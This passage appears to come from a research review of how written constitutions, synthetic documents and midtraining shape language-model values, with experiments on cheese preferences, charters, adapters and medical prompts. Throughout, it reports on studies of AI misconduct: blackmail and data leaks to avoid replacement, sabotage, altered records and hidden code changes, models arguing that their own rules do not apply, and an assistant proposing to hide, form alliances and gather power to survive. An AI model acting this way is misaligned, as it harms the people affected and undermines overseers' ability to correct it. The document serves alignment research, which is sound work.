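Kutasov and colleagues say their method can't replace good reinforcement learning, and they don't claim it would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating. They worked mainly with mid-sized and small Claude models, can't fully explain several of the results, and warn that other developers may depend on details they haven't documented. Their tests cover only some kinds of misconduct. Later case studies by Anthropic describe different failures in simulated workplaces, including agents that altered records or hid a change to code.

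Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, applied related methods to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The study is only partly independent, because Roger works at Anthropic. The researchers wrote three versions of a constitution with the same five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer certain cheeses. The model didn't have the last two preferences before this training, so the researchers could use them to test whether it had learned the constitution.

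The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents about the rules. Then gpt-oss-20b answered questions with the constitution in its prompt, and they trained it on the suitable answers with the constitution removed. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge. The trained models almost always chose the listed cheeses and the American companies, which the original model rarely did. The written rules overrode the generator's defaults, although training on the answers alone may not explain this.

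The training did not reduce agentic misalignment. Models trained on two of the constitutions behaved harmfully somewhat more often than the original model, and models trained on the third did so about as often. This counts against the idea that any constitution, taught this way, will prevent blackmail. It is weaker evidence against the difficult-advice pipeline, which depended most on rewriting the answers, because Khursheed and colleagues describe filtering answers for consistency with the constitution but not rewriting them. The rule about America could also have increased harmful behavior, because in one version of the blackmail test the assistant's assigned goal is to serve American interests, and Claude cited that goal as a reason to blackmail.

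The three constitutions gave different reasons for their rules. One gave none, one said that the rules applied because they were in the constitution, and one justified its rules by American interests. For instance, its reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. These differences had little effect on the results. None of the versions explained why harming people is wrong, so good moral reasons might still help, but the comparison suggests that adding just any reason won't.

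Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for breaking a rule: the models had to answer harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Halfway through, the constitution-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model given the same training. By the end, the rates were about equal. The constitution-trained models prefaced 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model. One such argument described a shiv, an improvised knife, as "just a small weapon". The rule forbids help with "serious harm" but leaves the model to judge what is serious, and the new training rewarded it for treating very little harm as serious.

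## Written principles turned into training documents

With synthetic documents, the student model trains on the principles themselves, quoted in articles, applied in memos and acted out in stories, rather than only on answers that follow from them, as in context distillation. Developers usually add such documents after pretraining and before fine-tuning on conversations, a stage researchers call midtraining.

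### From one constitution to a large corpus

A generator that gets the same constitution and request a hundred thousand times will write much the same article each time. Kutasov and colleagues dealt with this by using the branching list of document types and subtypes described earlier. One subtype was a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. With the whole constitution in its prompt, Claude wrote several documents for a subtype in one session, which made repetition less likely. A fresh instance then compared each draft with the constitution and rewrote it. Finally, Claude scored the documents for consistency with the constitution, and the researchers kept only those that scored well.

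The researchers also wrote general instructions that went into the prompt at each step. They asked for realistic documents that contained no facts beyond those in the constitution, because the student would also learn any invented facts. Some documents were to be neutral or even critical about the constitution, but any words attributed to Claude had to comply with it fully, in case the student picked up bad conduct from a quotation.

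In one experiment, about 12,000 stories totaled some 30 million tokens, an average of 2,500 each. If the other documents were of similar length, the full corpus of more than 300 million tokens contained roughly 120,000 documents. The constitution can't supply the content of all that text, so the generator has to invent most of it. In a magazine column about the tax example, for instance, the generator would have to set a threshold for how much hidden income counts as serious harm, and the student would learn that threshold.

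### Documents or conversations

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the document form matters. They took several sets of documents about Claude's values and had Claude turn each document into a conversation, in which a user asked a suitable question and the assistant answered with a lightly rephrased version of the document. They then trained separate models on the documents and the conversations. The models trained on documents were better at recalling the constitution and less likely to make things up about it. On open-ended questions that called for the model's opinion, they did only slightly better.

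Their explanation is that a model takes in a great deal of true information from documents during pretraining, whereas conversations mostly teach it how to use what it knows. If an assistant in the training data states new facts about itself, the model could learn those facts, but it could also learn that assistants make things up when users ask about this subject. The researchers acknowledge that they don't fully understand the result.

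Models also learned less from documents that simply asserted that Claude has some trait than from documents that imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in a report on their country's constitution. Prohibitions may be especially hard to teach, which could be a problem for any constitution with a long list of them. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* cites work by Mayne and colleagues in which models learned imperfectly from documents containing negations.

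Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which is some evidence that models don't just learn to recite it. But models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, so the training had apparently taught the models about a character they didn't fully identify with.

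### The same cheeses for different reasons

The best evidence that the written principles themselves shape the student comes from an experiment on cheese preferences in *Model Spec Midtraining*, by Li and colleagues. The paper starts from the fact that several values can explain the same behaviour, which is also a problem for exemplar answers. A model that learns to prefer cream cheese to Brie might be learning to like affordable things, American things, or just cream cheese.

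The researchers wrote two specifications (their term for a document of principles) with the same cheese preferences, but one justified them by affordability and the other by pro-American values. A generator turned each specification into a varied set of documents. The researchers trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on each set, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

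The two models developed different preferences in areas that the conversations didn't cover. The model trained on documents about affordability consistently chose cheaper items in art, transport and fashion. The other model agreed more often with pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The researchers repeated the training four times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

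This is direct evidence that the difference between the models came from the reasons in the two specifications, as the generator expanded them. Pretraining and the examples of behaviour were the same for both models, so they can't explain the difference. The generator's default judgment can't easily explain it either, because one default would have pushed both models in the same direction.

The models expressed the intended values less often when the researchers kept the documents but replaced the cheese conversations with general instruction data. The conversations gave the models a preference, and the documents supplied a reason for it that extended it to new cases. In the tax example, documents about the author's actual reason for speaking to the friend first might likewise lead the student to extend the advice as the author intended.

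The cheese preferences were an easy case, though, because they were harmless, nothing in the fine-tuning data contradicted the reasons for them, and Llama's pretraining data surely contained many examples of both thrift and patriotism. An unusual value, or one that requires the model to give something up, may be harder to teach.

### Fewer example conversations

Li and colleagues then tried the method on agentic misalignment, using a specification about self-preservation and protecting goals. The specification explained how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced.

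After training on the documents, the models trained on simple conversations of one question and one answer, in which the assistant behaved as the specification required. The test put the model in a very different situation, as a company's email agent that discovered from its messages that the company might replace it. The model had a chance to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee, but to behave well it had to accept being replaced.

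For comparison, the researchers trained other models on conversations but no documents. In one version, the conversations included the assistant's reasoning before each answer, as in the fine-tuning stage of OpenAI's deliberative alignment method.

| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the below | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
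| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Li and colleagues' claim that neither documents nor conversations alone came close to the combination holds for Qwen2.5 but not for Qwen3. In Qwen3, conversations with reasoning achieved about 85% of the reduction without any documents. Qwen3 may have been better at learning from written reasoning, which would make the documents less necessary.

The documents also let the researchers leave the reasoning out of the conversations. On both models, training on documents and then on plain answers worked better than training on conversations with reasoning. This could be useful because developers monitor a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, and training a model to produce approved reasoning could make that reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model will do.

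To see how many conversations the documents could replace, the researchers kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. Adding the documents helped at every number of conversations. With them, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach a comparable result. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer without reasoning and about 10 times fewer with reasoning.

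A team of people could write 2,000 careful answers but probably not 80,000. If the same ratio of 40 held for human-written answers, training on documents based on a short specification could reduce the number of answers needed to what a team could write in a few months. Nobody has tested this, because these experiments varied the amount of training data and not the share that people wrote.

The advantage disappeared when there was plenty of data with reasoning. At the largest data sizes, Qwen3 trained only on conversations with reasoning did as well as Qwen3 also trained on documents. Both misbehaved in almost no trials, so the test was too easy to show a difference between them. Li and colleagues conclude that the method might add little when a developer already trains heavily on reasoning. They ran this experiment with only one random seed, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

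They also used the method to compare specifications that contain only rules with ones that explain the values behind them.

### Stories about well-behaved AI

Kutasov and colleagues tried fiction because they suspected that Claude was responding to the blackmail test as if it were the opening of a dramatic story. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Its safety training had evidently tied good behaviour partly to the name Claude, leaving worse expectations of how AIs in general behave.

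To change those expectations, the researchers gave a base model the constitution and had it write stories about an AI that follows it. The stories were plainly fictional and didn't target blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on general conversations led to significantly less misconduct than training on the conversations alone.

The researchers wrote later stories to show good "mental health". The AI characters set boundaries, dealt with self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations, and the narration described what they thought and felt. A story can show the reasons for an action in a way that a transcript can't. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to other documents reduced blackmail and related misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the documents.

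Training on a large set of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on positive stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Larger sets worked better, and the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. The smaller sets were not random samples of the larger ones, so differences in content may explain part of that trend.

These results show less clearly than the cheese experiment what the constitution contributed. Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories showing AI as kind and ethical might have worked. If so, the student would have learned decent conduct that most generators can write about without guidance, and a different constitution might have made little difference. Training a student on stories about kind, ethical AI written without the constitution would have tested this.

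The researchers also checked whether the effect survived reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general fine-tuning. The other three trained first on constitutional documents, then on conversations that were either general, about avoiding harm, or about the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions trained on documents kept their advantage and continued to improve.

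This result is encouraging, but the reinforcement learning rewarded the same sort of conduct that the documents promoted, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the rewards were unrelated to the constitution or favoured something else. Other researchers have studied those conditions and found worse results.

### When later training has other aims

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested training documents on a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model. The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects the models trained on it. They ranged from news articles to film plots and described an AI that faced a choice and acted well or badly. One copy of the model trained on 230,000 documents about good conduct, another on the same number about bad conduct, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason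 about mathematics, coding and similar problems through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but had no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions much like the situations in the documents, the model trained on good conduct did best and the one trained on bad conduct did worst, as expected. But on most tests in ordinary conversation, those two did about equally well, and at least as well as the model trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average.

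Oddly, stories of AI behaving badly could improve a model. OpenAI's researchers suggest that both sets of documents made questions of good and bad conduct more prominent to the model, so it learned better behaviour faster in later training. If so, the documents' topic had some effect, but whether they approved of good or bad conduct had very little.

These documents did not come from a constitution, and without safety training, there were none of the conversations that made documents work so well in other studies. The results don't contradict those of Li and colleagues, but they suggest that the effect of training on a few hundred million tokens about good behaviour can't be relied on to last through a long period of training on something else.

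*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) comes closer to testing written principles. It uses an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter that gives priority to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year. Another set described clerks who choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of one set or the other. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew with priority under the charter was also the cheapest.

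As with the cheeses, the documents determined how each model generalized from these ambiguous examples. When the charter later favored a crew that wasn't the cheapest, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time and the other model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

The researchers then changed 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, so that they clearly favoured the opposite motive. The charter model's rate fell from 90% to 13%, and the other model's from 92% to 46%. The changed examples contained at most 80,000 tokens, less than 0.05% of the number in the documents. They also made the charter model more sensitive to price, so that it followed the charter less as the cost of doing so rose.

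In conversation, the charter model seemed unchanged. Its answers still showed knowledge of the charter, and they included mentions of it and claims to put rules before profit about as often as before. A developer who checked only the model's statements about its principles would have missed the change.

This result is especially concerning when a model also writes the fine-tuning data. If the generator misapplied a constitution in 2% of its answers, always favoring its own default, those answers would be much like the 164 examples. Random mistakes would probably do less damage, because they would not all support the same competing rule. So a developer can't count on good documents to make up for small but consistent errors in the answers.

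### Rules that nobody demonstrated

Developers hope documents will teach a student to follow principles that never come up in fine-tuning. To test this, the stress-testing researchers left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples but covered all seven in the documents. This time, every example clearly favoured the charter. GLM-4.5-Air followed the two missing clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version trained on unrelated documents. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

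Some of that gain came from documents that showed clerks applying the two clauses. When the researchers replaced these with an equal amount of text that only described the clauses, the gain shrank in both models. Documents therefore seem to teach partly by example, as conversations do. This limits what description alone can be expected to teach, since an author can't demonstrate a principle in every kind of case.

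A second invented setting gave a worse result. The researchers wrote documents about "Python 4", a fictional programming language in which every line ends in two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". Fine-tuning taught the models the rules it demonstrated, but models of every size tested followed the other rules less often after fine-tuning than before.

The researchers also replaced fine-tuning on the ambiguous voyages with reinforcement learning, using a smaller Gemma model. The documents raised the model's use of the charter by 34 points over a control model after ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without a reasoning stage. Models that reasoned sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

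These numbers may not apply directly to moral values. The charter is an arbitrary procedure that settles ties by registry rank, and nothing in pretraining supports it, whereas millions of ordinary documents would support honesty or kindness. Most of the results come from a single training run. The researchers also point out that AI companies may have better unpublished methods.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* cites a study by Cho and colleagues, who found that constitutional documents helped in several settings but helped less when a model had to resist active pressure. It also cites O'Brien and colleagues, who found that midtraining can influence what a model learns from later training, but that the effect depends on the details of the set-up.

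### Starting at the beginning of pretraining

One possible reason for these failures is that the documents are added too late in training. *Alignment Pretraining* describes evidence that models resist further training and drift back towards tendencies from pretraining. That would make the effects of early training last, but it could also make documents added at the end less effective. A corpus of 300 million tokens is at most 0.006% of a typical pretraining run.

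Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried adding the principles from the start. They gave a Qwen model a constitution and had it write comments, averaging 53 tokens, on about 10% of the documents in a pretraining set. Each comment was in the first person, responded to the text so far and cited relevant articles of the constitution. About half of the annotated text was harmful, and the rest was randomly selected harmless text. The comments made up 0.55% of the training tokens.

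The researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. One was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, another only near the end, and a third not at all. They then fine-tuned all three on the same 300,000 conversations, which the generator had written with the constitution in its prompt.

The timing of the comments made a large difference on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data. The model trained on the comments from the start chose the risky, unethical option 19 points less often than the model trained on them late, and 18 points less often than the model trained without them. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other two ranked learning and creativity highest. In smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens, the advantages were only about 4 and 2 points, so the benefit may grow with scale. Late comments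 worked at least as well as early ones for resisting jailbreaks.

These late comments did not change the model's values, but the late documents in the cheese experiment did. The methods differ enough to explain this. Li and colleagues' documents discussed the reasons for a principle at length, while the comments were a sentence or two attached to text about something else. The models in the cheese experiment were also larger and had far more pretraining.

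Minder and colleagues found clear evidence that a principle can pass from pretraining into conversation. They removed every fine-tuning conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution, then asked the models questions relevant to that article. The model that had seen the comments from the start still cited the article 21% as often as it did after the full fine-tuning. The model without comments never cited it, because it had no way of knowing that the article existed.

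Even values taught this early depended on later training. Most of the advantage on moral dilemmas disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned on the original answers to the prompts instead of answers written in the style of the comments. Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened the values of all the models, although the early model kept its lead. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety conversations restored most of what the models had lost. The researchers haven't tested whether the values survive reinforcement learning, and the models are too small to test for behaviors such as blackmail.

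### What unrelated training did to compassion

Forgetting was also the main problem in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. Training on documents initially produced a score of 77% on the paper's animal-welfare test, compared with 40% for training on questions and answers. After further training on 2,500 examples of unrelated instructions, the scores were 48% and 42%. After 5,000 examples, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, no longer a significant difference.

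Most of the loss happened during the first 2,500 examples. After that, both scores rose, even though the examples were unrelated to animals. Learning to answer questions seems by itself to raise scores on this test, so some of the later convergence may have little to do with values.

In another comparison from the same project, which held up better, the researchers trained one model on documents about animal welfare and another on documents about building denser cities. The animal-welfare model also showed more compassion towards people, although its documents never mentioned them, and the difference remained after further instruction training. The experiment was small and used a 15-question test, but it suggests that training on a narrow set of documents can strengthen a broader value.

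In the project's comparison of three generators, the student trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's documents scored 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for the one trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3% for the one trained on Grok-4-Fast's. But Gemini also graded the answers, and the researchers trained only one student for each generator.

### Separating the content from the form

Training on any large set of synthetic documents changes a model in ways unrelated to the principles in them. The model picks up the generator's tone, favourite phrases and usual sentence length. A comparison with a model not trained on the documents therefore measures these effects together with those of the principles.

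*Constitutional adapters* offers a way to separate them. It used Claude Opus 5 to write two sets of advice conversations and stories, following nearly the same procedure for both. One set was based on Claude's constitution, and the other on a handbook about careful work that Claude Fable 5.1 had written to contain no moral content. Each set had about 18,000 items and about 45 million tokens, and the two were similar in length and variety.

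Instead of retraining a whole model, the researchers trained a low-rank adapter on each set. This is a small group of extra parameters that they could add to a model's existing ones. They then subtracted one adapter from the other:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \alpha\,(B_C A_C - B_K A_K)$$

Here *W* is one of the model's original tables of parameters. The product *B*<sub>C</sub>*A*<sub>C</sub> is the change learned from the constitution set, *B*<sub>K</sub>*A*<sub>K</sub> is the change learned from the careful-work set, and α sets the strength. The subtraction cancels what the two changes share, such as tone and format, and leaves what is specific to the constitution.

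The careful-work adapter made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model easier to jailbreak and less likely to refuse requests in general. The constitution adapter had the opposite effect, even though neither adapter's training data contained any harmful requests. The constitution adapter raised the model's rate of successful defence against multi-turn attacks by about 15 points, and the subtracted version raised it by about 30. If the effects simply add up, the form of the data lowered the rate by about 15 points and the content of the constitution raised it by about 30. Comparing a trained model with an untrained one would then show only half of what the principles contributed.

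The constitution adapter and the subtracted version also nearly eliminated leaks of embarrassing information in tests of agentic misalignment. Part of this improvement may come from a general reluctance to comply, because the subtracted version refused 10 to 18 percentage points more of the harmless requests in two tests designed to provoke needless refusals. Three other families of small models showed similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

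Subtraction removes the generator's style more reliably than its moral judgments. Opus 5 rarely has to decide whether loyalty matters more than the law when it writes a story about careful record-keeping, so its judgments on such questions appear mainly in the constitution set and remain after the subtraction. Removing them too would require a control set that covers the same dilemmas, written by Opus 5 without the constitution in its prompt.

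## How the wording, length and authorship of the principles matter

Most experiments described so far kept one set of principles and varied the training method or the amount of data. A few studies instead changed the principles, by adding more, making them broader, explaining them, or letting a model write them.

### More principles, or more versions of one

Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles used in the revision stage of Constitutional AI. This made no significant difference to how harmless the revised answers were, as scored by a preference model trained on human judgments. They believed that a longer list produced more varied revisions, which gives later reinforcement learning more kinds of answer to explore, but they did not measure the variety.

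It doesn't follow that one principle is as good as 16. Many of the 16 were similar and dealt with harm in general, so a program that picked one at random made nearly the same request each time. A principle about something else, such as keeping confidences, might have changed the answers a lot without affecting a harmlessness score.

Several wordings of one idea can still be useful. Bai and colleagues had a model compare pairs of answers and found that drawing from 16 principles gave more robust results than using the same one throughout. Any single wording has accidental features, which affect the whole dataset if no other wording is used. "Choose what a caring friend would say" may favour warmth where the author only meant candour. With several wordings, these effects partly cancel out. The researchers also thought the model behaved better after they rewrote some principles to discourage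 accusatory or exaggerated responses, so rewording a principle may achieve more than adding one.

The number of principles is also hard to define, because principles can overlap. *C3AI* (2025) started with 58 of Anthropic's principles and used 300 conversations to select 15 for training. Four of the 15 concern cultural sensitivity, and several others concern freedom or equality, so one could as easily count them as ten.

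### One broad principle against twenty specific ones

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested how general a principle can be. They wanted to discourage an assistant from expressing a desire for power, self-preservation or self-replication, a taste for risk, or insistence on an identity of its own. The specific version had four principles for each of these five traits. In the broad version, the criterion was, in effect, which answer was best for humanity.

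A base model with 175 billion parameters compared pairs of answers using either the specific principles or the broad one, and the researchers trained preference models on its choices. In the most controlled comparison, the questions and answers were identical and only the principles differed. The researchers tested the preference models on nine sets of about 1,000 questions, each with a harmless answer and a risky one. The specific principles gave slightly better results on average, though the broad principle did nearly as well for some traits. On identity, the preference model trained with the broad principle chose the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest this is because an AI's claims to an identity have a weaker connection to the good of humanity.

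The broad principle did better on harms that the specific principles did not mention. The researchers tested this on 500 pairs of answers where four crowdworkers had agreed which answer was less harmful. Preference models trained with the broad principle were more accurate on these pairs than the best model trained with the specific principles. One broad-principle model, trained on a wider range of questions, was also more accurate than a preference model trained on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness.

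The size of the preference model also mattered. With the same training data, models of 52 billion parameters or fewer learned to detect ordinary harm fairly well from the broad principle, but only the 175-billion-parameter model learned to detect most of the five traits.

The researchers also trained assistants by reinforcement learning and asked each one what it would do if others might take away something essential to its survival. The assistant trained with the original principles about harm suggested hiding the thing, making alliances and building up its power. An assistant trained with the broad principle, along with human judgments of helpfulness, replied that its role was to serve humanity and that it would not deceive anyone to survive. Crowdworkers found the two almost equally harmless in ordinary conversation. The broad principle evidently covered behavior that the original ones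 had missed.

But this "single" principle was less general than it sounds. The researchers wrote nine wordings and drew one at random for each comparison. Three refer to an AI's own interests or desires, and four refer to threats, risks or harm to humanity. The other two mention only what someone devoted to humanity would prefer. Since most of the five traits concern what an AI wants for itself, the wordings gave the feedback model a strong hint. A principle that didn't mention AI or danger would have been a harder test of generality.

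### Why a broad principle depends on the generator

In an invented example, a generator compares two answers to the user whose friend hid three years of income, one that advises speaking to the friend and one that advises reporting him. Without any principle, the generator picks the first in 85% of comparisons. If the developer adds "choose the answer that is best for humanity", the figure will probably stay near 85%, because applying that principle depends on the same ideas about loyalty and law that produced the generator's default. "Choose the answer that gives the friend a chance to correct his tax return" might raise it to 97%, and a principle in favour of prompt reporting might lower it to 10%. Only the specific principles give the generator information about their author's view of this case.

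Kundu and colleagues expect an AI's interpretation of what is good for humanity to reflect a particular culture and to vary by language and era, presumably depending on the pretraining data. They call this a potentially huge problem. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* adds that such a bias toward well-represented perspectives may be hard to detect before the model's release.

Their own results contain a likely example. When they asked the assistant trained with the broad principle whether it would say that a country should welcome immigrants, it declined to give an opinion and explained that people, not AI systems, should decide such questions. It was similarly neutral on nearly all the statements about politics, religion and ethics in the test. Many developers would welcome this neutrality, but none of the nine wordings includes an instruction to be neutral. Perhaps the feedback model treated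 neutrality as good for humanity, or perhaps the assistant learned from the wordings about an AI's own interests that it shouldn't have opinions either.

Specific principles can fail too, because a model applying them can only choose from the answers available. If both answers tell the user to speak to the friend, a precise principle in favour of reporting him has no effect. Kundu and colleagues got better preference models when the pairs of answers came from a 6.4-billion-parameter model than from a 175-billion-parameter one, possibly because the smaller model's answers were more varied.

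### Rules, reasons and subrules

An author who wants more control than a broad principle gives can explain each rule or divide it into narrower ones. Li and colleagues compared these approaches using three specifications that shared the same five rules. The first gave only the rules. The second also explained at length the values and motives behind each rule. The third expanded each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second. The researchers trained Qwen models on documents about one of the specifications and then on example conversations with reasoning. The total amount of training text was the same for all three specifications.

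It was reasonable to expect that either explaining the values behind the rules or adding more rules would help. A model that understands the purpose of a rule might work out what to do when no rule applies. But values may be too vague to constrain a model in an unfamiliar situation, where a more complete set of rules would leave less to interpretation.

Both additions reduced misconduct in the agentic misalignment tests. The researchers also read the models' reasoning and found a fault they call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act.

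| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with many subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Length can't explain why reasons worked better than subrules, because those two specifications were equally long. It might explain part of the advantage that both had over the bare rules. The generator had to produce the same volume of documents from the much shorter bare rules, so those documents were probably more repetitive or contained more invented detail. Padding the bare rules to the same length with neutral detail would have separated the effect of length from that of content. Qwen3 also showed little misuse to begin with, so the clearest difference between reasons and subrules comes from one model.

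A subrule can only prevent misreadings that its author anticipated. Suppose a rule forbids helping to conceal serious harm, and its subrules list fraud, violence and abuse. A model could still produce the excuse that three years of unpaid tax is none of these. That excuse is harder to make if the specification explains that concealment is wrong because it harms other people without their knowledge. Khursheed and colleagues observed a similar excuse, the "small weapon" argument, and none of their constitutions explained why harm is wrong.

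Reasons may also work in a less interesting way. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* repeated the cheese experiment on six models, as closely as the available data and code allowed. Each model trained on documents about affordability, on documents about America, or on neither, and then on conversations with or without the cheese preferences. If the documents give a model a reason for its preferences, the documents and cheese conversations together should do more than the sum of their separate effects. A standard measure of this is

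$$I = (T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{documents}}) - (T_{\text{conversations}} - T_{\text{neither}})$$

where *T* is how strongly the model shows a value, such as a preference for affordable things. If *I* is zero, the conversations have the same effect whether or not the model has seen the documents.

The reproduction found strong evidence that the documents changed models' values directly, but only weak evidence that they interacted with the cheese preferences, and the results varied a lot between models. This weakens the earlier conclusion that the documents mainly determined how the models extended their cheese preferences, because documents about America can make a model more pro-American without explaining anything about cheese. Similarly, the reasons in Li and colleagues' specification may have worked partly because they added more text in favour of good conduct. Attaching each reason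 to the wrong rule would test this. If misuse stayed near 2%, authors would need sound moral passages but would not need to match reasons carefully to rules.

Anthropic prefers to explain its rules. Its constitution for Claude accepts that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, and it keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions for the gravest harms. But it warns that training on a narrow rule can teach a broader and worse lesson. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the user, it might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the person. A generator of synthetic data could repeat such a rule in every answer on the subject. A simple search could detect this by counting recommendations to see a therapist, but checking whether 10,000 answers show real concern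 for the user takes much more work.

### Changing the constitution in the prompt

Constitutions can also be compared through prompting, without training. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedConstBench*, placed different texts in the system prompts of ten open models and asked the models about medical dilemmas. One text came from the American Medical Association's principles for doctors, another came from World Health Organization guidance on AI in health, and the third was a short safety prompt based on "first, do no harm". The results show how prompting changes answers, but not what a student model would learn from them. They are still relevant to synthetic data because a generator often writes with a constitution in its prompt.

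Claude generated the dilemmas from real cases in works on clinical ethics, and human reviewers kept 400. The other nine models scored each answer from 0 to 2 on 12 criteria, three for each of four principles of medical ethics. These results are averages of the ten models' published scores.

| Text in the prompt | Autonomy | Avoiding harm | Beneficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.64 | 1.77 | 1.89 | 1.36 |
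| AMA principles | 1.73 | 1.79 | 1.93 | 1.42 |
| WHO guidance | 1.73 | 1.77 | 1.87 | 1.53 |
| "First, do no harm" | 1.58 | 1.80 | 1.88 | 1.33 |

The WHO guidance emphasises patients' autonomy and fair access to care, and those are the scores it raised. The models already scored close to the maximum for beneficence (actively promoting the patient's welfare), so no text could have raised that score much, though a harder measure might have shown an effect. The safety prompt barely improved the score for avoiding harm and slightly reduced the scores for autonomy and justice, so a principle that emphasises one value can lower the score for another.

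The WHO guidance was the best text for eight of the ten models, but it lowered Llama 3 8B's overall score from 1.57 to 1.25, a drop the averages don't show. All four of that model's scores fell, including beneficence, which went from 1.78 to 1.37. This looks more like a general decline in its answers than a change of priorities. The same text slightly improved the model's scores on a set of 400 medical ethics questions that were more abstract, so testing a constitution on one kind of question may not reveal its effect on another.

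A short trial could catch such failures before a developer generates a large dataset. Yang and colleagues found that testing on 30 dilemmas gave the same best text for a model as testing on all 400 in about 90% of cases. The scoring also seems reasonably reliable. On 100 items, the models' combined scores correlated at 0.76 with those of three human annotators, close to the 0.79 between the annotators themselves.

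### Principles written for each question

General principles can be hard to apply, so another option is to have a model write new ones for every question. *SPRI* (Zhan, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) uses two models to do this. The first proposes principles for answering a user's message. The second, a critic, comments on them and scores them from 1 to 5. The first model revises the principles until they score at least 4 or it reaches the limit of four rounds. It then writes an answer under those principles, and the critic uses them to review the answer in the same way. People may supply an example principle, but they don't have to.

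The researchers tested this on 30 Reddit posts from people seeking emotional support. The task was to help each person see their situation differently, a technique psychologists call cognitive reappraisal. GPT-4 scored how well the answers followed principles that professional psychologists had written. Putting these principles in the prompt raised the average score by 11.3% over a simple request, while the model-written principles raised it by 6.1%.

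Zhan and colleagues describe the psychologists' principles and the model-written ones as comparable, but the model-written principles achieved only a little over half of the psychologists' gain, even with one of the psychologists' principles as an example. The measure favoured the psychologists' principles because it scored answers against their text. The model-written principles also raised the empathy score by 8.4%.

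The difficult-advice experiment left open whether a second attempt improves an answer without any principles to guide it. Another part of this test helps answer that question. Zhan and colleagues asked the models to revise their answers six times with only a general request to do better. On average, the revised answers followed the psychologists' principles less well than answers to the simple request. The task and models were different, but this suggests that the constitution did contribute to the rewriting step in the difficult-advice pipeline.

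SPRI can also generate training data. Base models fine-tuned on its answers improved substantially on TruthfulQA and kept their performance on other benchmarks. TruthfulQA questions have correct answers, so a model can write a useful principle by identifying a common misconception, but it can't do this for questions of value. For the tax case, it might write "encourage an honest conversation before involving the authorities", which just restates its default judgment as a rule. That would probably make the answers more consistent but no closer to a particular person's view.

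### Who wrote the anchor

Strictly, the principles in SPRI are not anchors, because people didn't write them. Claude's constitution is harder to classify. Anthropic says that Amanda Askell is its primary author and wrote most of the text, and that Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections. It also says that several Claude models gave feedback on drafts and in many cases "provided first-draft text" for the human authors. The acknowledgements don't identify those passages. Claude also generates training data from the finished document, so Claude models have contributed to both the anchor and the data made from it.

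*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) relied even more on models. It used them to build and refine a scoring guide based on a constitution, write the questions and candidate answers, produce grading examples, score the answers, and evaluate the resulting behaviour. People reviewed the AI-assisted writing and code.

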